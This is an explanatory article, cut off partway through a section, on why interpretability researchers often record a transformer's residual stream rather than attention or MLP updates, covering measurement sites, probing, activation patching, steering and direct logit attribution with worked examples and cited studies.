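# Why interpretability researchers often study the residual stream rather than attention or MLP outputs

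## The residual stream and what attention and MLP layers add to it

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn text into long lists of numbers and pass them through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers record the numbers while a model runs and try to work out what they represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this work could lead to a richer understanding of the model and more reliable control over it.

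Researchers who record a model's internal activity have to decide where in the network to record it. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of text it processes, and its attention and MLP layers change that vector only by adding other vectors to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Many researchers record this total at some depth rather than one of the additions on its own. The two can give quite different impressions of what the model represents.

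### From text to a running total

A model first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Its basic training task is to predict the next token. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and this embedding is the residual stream's first value at that token's position. The vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Older models also added a second vector that encoded the token's position in the text. Most recent models instead supply position inside the attention calculation, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), so their streams start from the embedding alone.

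The model then applies a stack of layers. Each has two sublayers, which papers often call layers too. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from the vector for "dog" six words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

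After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

In the standard design, the two halves of a layer do the following at each position:

x_mid = x_prev + Attn(norm(x_prev))

x_next = x_mid + MLP(norm(x_mid))

Here x_prev is the stream as it enters the layer, x_mid is the stream between the sublayers and x_next is the stream as it leaves. Attn also takes in the streams at earlier positions, though the notation doesn't show this. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply learned scaling factors. Norm acts only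 on the copy that enters the sublayer, so the stream itself is not rescaled. This is called pre-norm, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls it a prevalent choice. Doubling every entry of the stream therefore leaves the input to the next sublayer unchanged. Attention and MLP layers receive the stream's direction but not its length, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls "layernorm blindness".

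Write a_k for the vector that attention adds in layer k, and m_k for the vector that the MLP adds. Substituting each equation into the next, from the bottom of the stack to layer L, gives

x_L = embedding + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

The vectors a_k and m_k are the updates, which some papers call write-outs or deltas. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so its final stream at any position is exactly the sum of 193 vectors, one embedding and 192 updates. These terms are not independent, because each update depends on the sum of the terms before it, and researchers disagree about how much can be concluded from treating the stream as a sum.

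The model's logits can also be written as a sum. The unembedding is a linear map, so applying it to the total gives the same logits as applying it to each term and adding the results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum, with a separate term for every attention head, every MLP layer and the original embedding. The formula leaves out the normalisation that many models apply just before the unembedding. For a given input, normalisation divides all the terms by a common factor, but that factor depends on all of them.

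### A shared channel

The additive design comes from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced residual networks, in which a block of layers computes a function F(x) of its input x and a "shortcut connection" adds x back, so the block's output is F(x) + x. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), He, Zhang and colleagues argued that the shortcut should pass its input along unchanged, so that a signal has a direct path through the whole network. Both papers were about making very deep networks trainable.

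Interpretability researchers' shared view of the residual stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2021. The paper traces the idea back past residual networks to two earlier designs, highway networks and LSTMs, and describes the stream in a transformer as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every sublayer takes information from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another. Researchers usually call these operations "read" and "write", though they consist only of matrix multiplication and addition. Any information passing from an early layer to a late one has to travel along the stream.

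This linearity has several consequences. An attention head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, far fewer than the stream has, so two heads can use directions that do not overlap and avoid changing each other's information. Information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer removes it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give the same model. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the stream having no privileged basis. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream and rarely try to interpret individual coordinates.

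The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. An MLP layer usually has about four times as many neurons, or internal units, as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and so do the neurons in the layers above. Elhage and colleagues expected such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret. Partly for that reason, they chose to multiply out the weights that connect one component to another through the stream instead of studying the stream directly. Their paper still gave the stream its standard interpretation and helped make studying it popular.

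### The places that papers confuse

A "site" is a place in the network where a researcher records or alters activations. A single layer has at least eight sites worth distinguishing, and their names overlap badly.

| Site | What it contains | Size at one token position |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before attention (x_prev) | Embedding plus all updates from earlier layers | d, the width of the stream |
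| Stream between sublayers (x_mid) | x_prev plus this layer's attention output | d |
| Stream after the MLP (x_next) | x_mid plus this layer's MLP output; the next layer's x_prev | d |
| Attention output | The update from attention, summed over all heads | d |
| Single-head output | One head's share of that update | d |
| Attention pattern | One head's weights on the current and earlier tokens | One weight per token |
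| MLP output | The update from the MLP layer | d |
| MLP hidden activations | The neurons inside the MLP layer | Often about 4d |

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head first computes its attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much the current position draws on itself and on each earlier position. It then converts the stream at each of those positions into a short "value" vector, averages these vectors using the weights, and maps the average back up to the width of the stream to produce the head's output. Code usually joins the heads' short vectors end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals letting each head add its own output separately. A plot of an attention pattern shows where a head took information from. The information itself is in the head's output, a vector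 as wide as the stream.

An MLP layer's hidden activations can be confused with its output, which has fewer dimensions. The layer expands its input into the hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the result into the update it adds to the residual stream. Because the nonlinear function acts on one neuron at a time, single neurons inside the layer can be meaningful units in a way that single coordinates of the MLP output cannot.

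The usual terms add to the confusion. "Hidden state" and "embedding" are both common names for the residual stream at any depth. Barez and colleagues refer in the same sentence to the output of an MLP block, which is an update, and the output of an entire transformer layer, which is the running total. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained several hundred sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on Google's Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders cover attention, the MLP and the stream after the MLP. The MLP vectors are the updates added to the stream. The attention vectors are the heads' short vectors joined end to end, before the model applies the output matrix and a normalisation step and adds the result to the stream. Comparing the collection's "attention" and "MLP" results therefore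 means comparing different stages of the computation.

### When the update is something else

Not every model follows the two equations above. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on an open model with 20 billion parameters, describes a parallel layer:

x_next = x + Attn(norm_1(x)) + MLP(norm_2(x))

The developers chose this design mainly for efficiency, citing a 15% gain in training throughput from an earlier project. Because both updates start from the same x, interpretability researchers have no x_mid to record, and an MLP layer cannot respond to what attention adds in the same layer. The next layer is the first that can use that information.

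A second variation changes the updates themselves. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the attention step as x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)), which normalises the sublayer's output. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) named this two-sided arrangement and counted OLMo 2 as an example, although the formula in the OLMo 2 report does not normalise the input. In both designs, the normalised output is added to the stream. The raw attention output has a different length from this update, and the learned scaling factors can also give it a different direction, so a researcher who records the raw output is not recording what enters the stream.

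Splitting such an update between heads also takes an extra step, because the normalisation applies to the sum of their outputs. Suppose that sum has a root mean square of 4 and all the learned factors equal 1. A head whose raw output measures 8 along some direction then adds only 2 to the stream along that direction. If another head had been more active, the root mean square would have been larger and the first head would have added less, even with the same raw output.

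The original 2017 transformer applied the norm to the whole sum, x_next = norm(x + Attn(x)), and did the same for the MLP. This scheme, called post-norm, rescales everything accumulated so far at each sublayer, so the stream is no longer a plain sum of updates. Newer designs have largely replaced post-norm.

Some recent models use more than one residual stream. *mHC* (2025) proposed several parallel streams per token with a learned matrix that mixes them at every layer, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports on a language model with four. Each sublayer receives a weighted combination of the streams, and the model distributes the sublayer's output across all of them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly. However, each column of the mixing matrix must sum to one, so mixing moves content between the streams without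 changing their total. The sum of the four streams is therefore still the starting value plus a series of rescaled updates.

### A toy example

Suppose a pre-norm model with three layers is given a passage claiming that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, followed by a question about where the tower is. The model has stored Paris from training. Suppose also that a unit vector u in the residual stream represents "the context contradicts memory". The strength of this signal in any vector is that vector's dot product with u. The embedding has none of this signal. Attention in layer 1 combines the false claim with the question and adds 2 along u, layer 2 adds nothing along u, and the MLP in layer 3 adds −1.5.

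| Layer | Attention output along u | MLP output along u | Stream after the layer, along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

At layer 2, the updates are zero but the stream's value is 2, so everything in layer 3 can use the information about the contradiction. A researcher who looks only at the updates might wrongly conclude that the model holds no such information at that depth. However, the updates are needed to tell which layer supplied the signal, because the stream's value at layer 2 would be the same whether it came from layer 1 or layer 2.

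At layer 3, each measurement is misleading on its own. The stream's value of 0.5 looks like a faint signal, but a strong signal that the model has mostly cancelled would give the same number. The update of −1.5 shows the cancellation, but without the total it could be mistaken for evidence that the context agrees with memory.

Measuring at finer sites can also reveal some things and hide others. Layer 2's attention output of zero might be the sum of one head adding 1 and another subtracting 1, which would be visible only in the outputs of the individual heads. The attention pattern in layer 1 might show that the final token attends heavily to "Rome". That would be a useful clue to how the signal arose, but a pattern is a set of weights over tokens, so it has no component along u.

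The choice between studying the residual stream and studying attention or MLP outputs would matter less if researchers used a complete record, because they could subtract successive values of the stream to recover the updates, or add up the updates to recover the stream. (If the record has only one value of the stream per layer, subtraction gives the attention and MLP updates combined.) In practice, researchers tend to fit a tool to one site at a time, so it matters a great deal whether the vector at that site is a running total or a single update.

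### Four terms

A **probe** is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the input or output from activations. In the toy model, the rule "report a contradiction if the stream exceeds 1 along u" works after layers 1 and 2 but fails after layer 3. A successful probe shows that the information is present at a site, but not whether the model uses it.

**Activation patching** tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. Suppose a second prompt places the tower in Paris, so that the stream's component along u is 0 at every layer. Copying the layer 2 stream from the Rome run into the Paris run gives layer 3 a signal of 2 along u, while copying only layer 2's updates gives it none.

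**Steering** means adding a chosen vector to activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance adding 3u so that the model acts as though it had met a contradiction. In a pre-norm model with sequential sublayers, adding 3u to the attention output gives exactly the same x_mid as adding 3u to x_mid directly. Patching the two sites is not equivalent, because replacing the residual stream's value discards everything earlier layers added to it, while replacing a sublayer's output leaves the rest of the stream in place.

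**Superposition** means storing more features than there are dimensions, where a feature is anything in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in language models as a hypothesis with considerable evidence but no proof. Packing features this tightly causes interference. If an unrelated feature has strength 5 and its direction has a cosine of 0.1 with u, it contributes 0.5 along u. This matches the toy stream's value after layer 3, where 0.5 is all that remains of a real contradiction.

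## The case for studying the accumulated state

Researchers who prefer to record the residual stream usually point out first that it is the only channel between layers. If layer 5 computes a signal that marks a passage as sarcastic, that signal can affect layer 20 only if it is still in the stream or if a layer in between has used it and added its own result to the stream. On this view, the stream at a given depth is the model's working state, and each attention or MLP output is a change to that state.

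### The only route between layers

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It turns an idea from Elhage and colleagues into a formal proposition called residual-stream primacy. Under this proposition, the components of a standard pre-norm transformer can communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. Liang and colleagues leave models with extra connections, such as those with several residual streams, for future work.

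Attention at the tenth token uses the streams at all ten tokens, so the rest of the computation depends on a whole row of streams, one per token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a pre-norm transformer, the streams at all positions after any one layer determine the probabilities for the next token, however the model arrived at those streams. The paper's aim was to save memory. Models usually store the "keys" and "values" that attention heads compute for earlier tokens, but each layer computes both from the stream, so a program can discard and recompute them.

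To check this, Qasim and colleagues ran a small model, SmolLM2-135M, on a question about the capital of Australia and another about the language of France. At each of the 30 layers, they replaced the French run's residual stream with the Australian run's and ran the remaining layers. The model answered "Canberra" every time, with exactly the same output probabilities as in the Australian run. They got the same result at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. This claim follows from the architecture, so it needs less evidence than most claims about language models, and the two-prompt test mainly confirms that the code matches the algebra.

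Recomputing attention from the residual stream also requires the model's rules about position. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a moving window of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed everything without the stored keys and values, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the same as guessing. The recomputed values still matched the stored ones exactly, and the researchers attribute the drop to their simple recomputation method, which ignored the window's position offsets and its limits on attention.

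A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only to the whole row of streams, which researchers rarely record. A typical probe uses the stream at one position, often the last. Suppose a prompt mentions Rome early on, and a head in layer 25 brings this information to the final token. At layer 20, the final token's stream may contain nothing about Rome, even though the information is still in the streams at earlier positions and the model will use it later. The final position's stream determines the next-token probabilities on its own only after the last attention layer.

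### What an update can add

The second argument uses information theory. The mutual information I(Y; Z) measures how much the value of Z reduces uncertainty about some property Y, assuming an ideal decoder. The data-processing inequality states that applying a function f to Z cannot increase it:

I(Y; f(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z)

In the standard sequential design, an MLP output is a function of the stream at its own position, m_k = MLP(norm(x_mid)). It follows that

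I(Y; m_k) ≤ I(Y; x_mid)

for any property Y, whether Y is the topic of the text, the truth of a statement or the model's eventual answer. An MLP layer may bring in a fact from its weights, such as the country that Paris belongs to, but the stream must already identify Paris for the layer to do so. The MLP output usually carries strictly less than the stream. For one thing, anything encoded only in the stream's length is lost in norm. In a parallel layer the same inequality holds with x_prev in place of x_mid.

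Attention is different because its output at position t is a function of the residual streams entering the layer at positions 1 through t, so the inequality limits it only to the information those streams contain together. The output can easily contain something that the stream entering at t lacks, such as which earlier noun "it" refers to. Researchers who want to catch information as it arrives at a position therefore have a good reason to look at attention outputs.

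If the representation includes every position, the inequality also covers attention. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves a result of this kind for "binding information", or information about which features belong to which object, such as whether a scene contains a red cube and a blue ball or a blue cube and a red ball. In any deterministic model where each layer computes its representation from the previous layer's, this information cannot increase from one layer to the next.

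The first of the argument's two limits is that the inequality compares the MLP output, m_k, with the stream just before it, x_mid, whereas many researchers record the stream just after it, x_next = x_mid + m_k. Adding two vectors can destroy information that each of them held. Suppose x_mid has a component of +1 along some direction when the context contradicts the model's memory and −1 when it agrees, and the MLP adds the opposite value. That component of x_next is then 0 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, although x_mid and m_k each can.

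The second limit is more damaging, because mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to decode. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encryption. For a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but decrypting it makes it far more useful to everyone else. Neural networks can also make information easier to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that each layer has no more information than the one before, yet finds that linear classifiers predict the target labels better from deeper layers.

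Taken literally, the data-processing argument also implies that the prompt is the best thing to study, since a language model computes its activations from it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes this point about BERT, an older language model whose representations provably contain the same information about any task as the original sentence. Researchers use the representations because they are easier to work with. The argument can show that an MLP output gets all its information from the residual stream, but not that a linear probe will do better on the stream.

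Sometimes the probe will do worse. Suppose the stream before an MLP encodes whether a sentence is a question and whether it is in French, each along its own direction. No linear probe can reliably tell whether exactly one of the two is true, because that requires combining them nonlinearly. The MLP can compute the combination and add it along a new direction, w. A probe on the MLP output then finds it at once. A probe on the stream after the MLP measures

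w · x_next = w · x_mid + w · m_k

so it gets the same signal plus whatever the stream already had along w. If that earlier content is small, or if the probe can find a nearby direction where it is small, the stream does just as well. If not, the MLP output is easier to read, despite containing no more information than x_mid.

A related problem is that, because of superposition, a linear probe can perform poorly on the stream even when the information is there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which a network stores two features in one dimension by giving one positive values and the other negative values. If the features are rarely active together, a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and the same decoder with the sign flipped recovers the second. A linear decoder leaves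 at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

### Four observation points

Liang and colleagues rank the places where a researcher can measure a model's uncertainty by how much information each contains. They distinguish four, which they call lenses:

1. the separate updates from attention heads and MLP layers, along with the embedding;
2. the residual stream;
3. the probabilities over the next token;
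4. the probabilities over meanings, where "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer.

Each entry in the list determines the next one. Adding up the updates gives the stream, applying the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax gives token probabilities, and grouping answers with the same meaning gives the last entry. Each step also loses information, since the sum doesn't record which component contributed what, the normalisation removes the length of the stream vector, and grouping by meaning removes the wording.

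Liang and colleagues include a proposition on residual-stream primacy, but they rank the complete set of updates up to a given layer above the stream. A single MLP output does not rank above the stream because it does not determine it. The complete set is also unwieldy. By its last layer, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has produced 1,056 separate updates at every token, counting one per head and one per MLP, and their sum is one vector. Liang and colleagues advise choosing the last item in the ranking that still determines the quantity of interest, because a method that starts higher up has to learn to ignore irrelevant detail. For a property that depends only on the total, that item is the stream or something computed from it, while identifying which head was responsible requires the individual updates.

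Liang and colleagues tested the ranking by training probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They used two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, which are open-ended and factual, and MMLU, which is multiple choice. The first probe used only features based on the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 further sampled answers. Later probes added features from token probabilities, then the residual stream, then the updates. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

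| Questions and model | Meanings only | + token probabilities | + stream | + updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA, Llama Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA, Qwen base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| PopQA, Llama Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
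| MMLU, Qwen Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU, Qwen base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU, Llama Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The scores mostly rise slightly from left to right. The stream helps most with Qwen Instruct on open-ended questions, where it adds 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA. Elsewhere it adds less than 0.01. Liang and colleagues found that it was most useful for errors the model had made with high confidence, where token probabilities are misleading. In three places the score falls slightly when the probe gets more features. Adding features cannot remove information, so these drops presumably occur because the probe is hard to fit to limited data.

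In the last column, adding the updates to a probe that already has the stream changes its score by between −0.005 and +0.009. This mildly supports recording the stream rather than the updates, at least for this one property. The experiment doesn't compare the two sites directly, because no probe had the updates alone. The experiments on conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge, discussed later, compare them more directly.

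### What the stream retains about an image

The gap between the residual stream and the output can be much wider than these scores suggest. Correctness is closely tied to the answer, so token probabilities already contain most of the signal about it. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) examines details that have little or nothing to do with the answer.

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple showed images to three vision-language models and asked questions that the models had to answer in one word, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. Some images were computer-generated scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, and others were photographs. The researchers then trained linear probes on the residual stream that produced the one-word answer and on the model's highest output scores.

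In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the residual stream identified the colour of the object being asked about with a balanced accuracy, which weights each category equally, of 0.85, compared with 0.12 for guessing. It identified shape perfectly, and scored 0.84 for material and 0.89 for size, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The question always mentioned the shape but often left out the other attributes. When the probe had only the top two output scores, in effect those for "yes" and "no", its accuracy on colour fell to 0.14.

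The stream also contained information about objects that the question never mentioned. The probe's estimate of how many other objects were in the scene was off by 0.60 on average, against 2.00 for the baseline. In the photographs, a probe could tell with 0.94 accuracy whether a person was present when the question was about something else. Accuracy was lower for the colour, size, material and shape of background objects in the generated scenes, ranging from 0.56 to 0.87 across the three models, where guessing would score 0.50. Fedzechkina and colleagues nonetheless call the stream an "oracle" and describe its accuracy on nearly all attributes as close to the ceiling.

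The final scores also retained a surprising amount of information. Using about the top 500 scores instead of two, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B matched a probe on the stream for the target's colour and came within 0.02 for its material and size. It did worse on the background objects. Since the final scores are a function of the final stream, the comparison supports the ranking by Liang and colleagues at the step from stream to output. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not probe attention or MLP outputs, so their results can't be used to rank the stream against those outputs. But the results make it plausible that a researcher who records the stream at one token will find traces of much of what the model has processed, whether or not it affects the answer.

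### Comparing one depth with another

A third argument is convenience. The stream has the same width at every layer and is always the input to everything that follows, so researchers can apply one method at every depth and plot the results as a single curve. Fedzechkina and colleagues did this to choose where to probe. Their best results came from intermediate layers in all three models, though the last layer was usually about as good.

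One reason to study the residual stream is that its successive states are versions of one object. This is a stronger reason than the stream's width, which attention and MLP outputs share. A signal with the same strength at two successive depths of the stream has persisted, whereas the same strength in two successive MLP outputs means the model has added it twice. Because the stream's states share a format, researchers can also pass an intermediate state to the unembedding as though it were the final one, which is the basis of the logit lens and of later tools such as the Jacobian lens.

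*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains a single sparse autoencoder on the residual stream from all layers. It treats each layer's state as a separate training example, so a model with 24 layers supplies 24 examples per token. Researchers can then see at which layers a given feature becomes active and fades. The paper contrasts this with an autoencoder that describes all layers at once with one set of active features, which can't show how a feature's activity changes between layers.

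Comparing residual stream vectors across layers requires care. The model normalises the vector before each sublayer, so a component of strength 2 has less influence in a long vector than in a short one. The meaning of a direction can also change with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* predicts that early layers mainly encode the token and its position, while later layers encode more complex properties of the context.

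### The middle of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known use of the residual stream is probably in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024). The team at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time, and explained why they chose it. Earlier work had mostly used much smaller models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one.

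One reason was that the stream is narrower than the layer of neurons inside the MLP, so an autoencoder for it needs less computation. An autoencoder has roughly two weights for every pairing of an input entry with a feature. With a stream of 4,096 entries and a million features, that makes about 8 billion weights. An MLP layer with four times as many neurons would require about 33 billion. The stream does not have this advantage over the MLP's output, which is the same width, so an autoencoder for either would need the same amount of computation.

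Another reason was a problem that Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Training optimizes a model's predictions, which largely don't depend on which layer computes a given feature, so several layers may each compute part of it. Suppose three MLP layers each add 1 along the direction for "sarcasm". An autoencoder trained on any one of their outputs gets a third of the signal, and its sparsity penalty, which pushes weak activations towards zero, may remove even that. The residual stream after the third layer has the full strength of 3. If the three layers instead add different vectors in fixed proportions, the stream contains one combined direction, while three separate autoencoders would find three fragments.

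Templeton and colleagues did not think this fully solved the problem. An autoencoder in the middle of the model has access only to what earlier layers have contributed, so it captures an incomplete version of any feature that later layers help to build. As in the toy example, the sum also does not show which layers supplied the signal.

The team's third reason was that they expected the middle of the model to contain the most interesting abstract features. This is a reason to study a middle layer, but not a reason to study the stream rather than the updates.

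"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained three autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the stream. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of mistakes in computer code. Raising it made the model report an error in a program that had none.

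Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the autoencoder's features merely duplicated neurons in earlier MLP layers. For 82% of the features they examined in the smallest autoencoder, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. These results were evidence that the stream contains meaningful directions that looking at single neurons does not reveal. The experiment showed that the stream was a good place to look, but not that it was the best, because the team did not train autoencoders on Sonnet's attention or MLP outputs. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the team thought it had probably missed most of the features in the layer. Later work on sparse dictionaries has improved on these methods and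 covered more sites.

Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream, but they wrote that they would ideally like to use transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input and so describe the computation the layer performs. The obstacle was cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread across several layers. A transcoder for one layer would capture only that layer's share of the feature.

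## The case for studying the separate updates

As the toy example showed, we cannot tell from a value of the residual stream which component supplied a signal. This hardly matters for building a detector, which only needs the signal, but explaining how the model reached its answer requires identifying the components responsible.

In a typical case, the tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* asks Llama 3.3 70B which of Brad Pitt, Isaac Newton and Michael Jackson shares a profession with Albert Einstein, then asks the same question about Taylor Swift. It copies the stream from the Einstein run into the Swift run, one layer and one token at a time, and measures how far the score for Newton recovers. The copied stream matters most at "Einstein" in early layers, around "Newton" in middle layers, and at the final token by layer 34. This locates the information fairly well, but by that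 depth the model has added about 70 updates to the final token's stream, and any of them might have brought the information in. The tutorial warns that patching the stream does not identify the attention layer, head or MLP layer responsible.

### Splitting a score between the updates

The standard tool for assigning credit is direct logit attribution, which splits a token's score into one contribution per update. It extends the sum of logits given earlier to include the final normalisation. Let v_t be the unembedding vector for token t, with RMSNorm's learned factors multiplied in, and let r be the root mean square of the final stream, x_L. Then

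logit(t) = (v_t · x_L) / r

and replacing x_L with the sum of its terms gives

logit(t) = (v_t · embedding) / r + (v_t · a_1) / r + (v_t · m_1) / r + … + (v_t · m_L) / r

Each update has its own dot product, and each attention update splits further into one dot product per head. LayerNorm subtracts the average, which is a linear operation, so it can go into v_t as well. Because r depends on all the terms, direct logit attribution keeps it fixed at its value from that run.

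Researchers usually compare two candidate answers, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a two-layer model whose residual stream has only two entries completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Let the unembedding vectors v_Mary and v_John be (2, 0) and (0, 2). The final stream is (7, 1), so r, the root mean square of its entries, is 5.

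| Term | Vector | Part of Mary's score | Part of John's score | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| MLP, layer 1 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Attention, layer 2 | (6, −1) | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 |
| MLP, layer 2 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The separate updates show how each layer affects Mary's lead over John, which the final stream does not show. The second attention layer contributes 2.8, more than the whole lead, because the first attention layer raised John's score relative to Mary's. The last MLP lowers both names' scores equally, so it has no effect on the choice between them.

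Removing a component can change the output by a different amount than its attribution. Subtracting the second attention layer's 2.8 from Mary's lead suggests that John would be ahead by 0.4. But if that layer's update is removed and the others are kept, the stream becomes (1, 2), r falls to about 1.6, and John leads by about 1.3. In a real model, the MLP after that layer would also receive a different input and add a different update.

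### The heads that copy names

Sentences like the one about Mary and John come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper sought to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, picks the name that appears only once, a task called indirect object identification. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

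The team worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its output on the direct path to the logits with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, leaving the other heads' outputs unchanged. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) increased the correct name's lead, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduced it.

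To see what the helpful heads added, the team took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of each name. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. These dot products left out the final normalisation, which the team found complicated to approximate, but approximating it gave similar results. In another test, they calculated what each head would add if it attended only to a given name. For the three helpful heads, which the team called "name movers", that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

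The two harmful heads instead attend to names and add vectors that lower those names' scores. Wang and colleagues speculated that this protects the model from confident mistakes. In the final stream, the contributions of both groups are combined into a single lead, so someone who recorded only that total would have no reason to suspect that two heads were consistently lowering the right answer's score.

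Direct logit attribution finds only the last step of such a process. The name movers attend to the right name because earlier heads reduce their attention to the repeated one. Such an earlier head could be essential even if its output had a dot product of zero with both names. The team found these heads with a second round of patching, targeting the vectors that determine where the name movers attend. The attributions can also mislead if a later layer erases what an earlier one added.

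The finished circuit contained 26 attention heads in seven classes but no MLPs, so even this unusually detailed account of the updates covered only those from attention. Removing any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

### Changes that cancel within a layer

Opposing updates also appear in broader measurements. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied multiple-choice questions in 14 models and 12 benchmarks. At several depths, Eliasof took the stream at every token of a prompt, subtracted the average over tokens, and calculated how strongly each pair of tokens varied together. This gives a covariance matrix with one row and one column per token. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the variation follows each of a set of independent patterns. If p_i is the i-th eigenvalue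 divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The effective rank is 4 when four patterns each account for a quarter of the variation, about 2.6 when one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, and 1 when a single pattern accounts for all of it.

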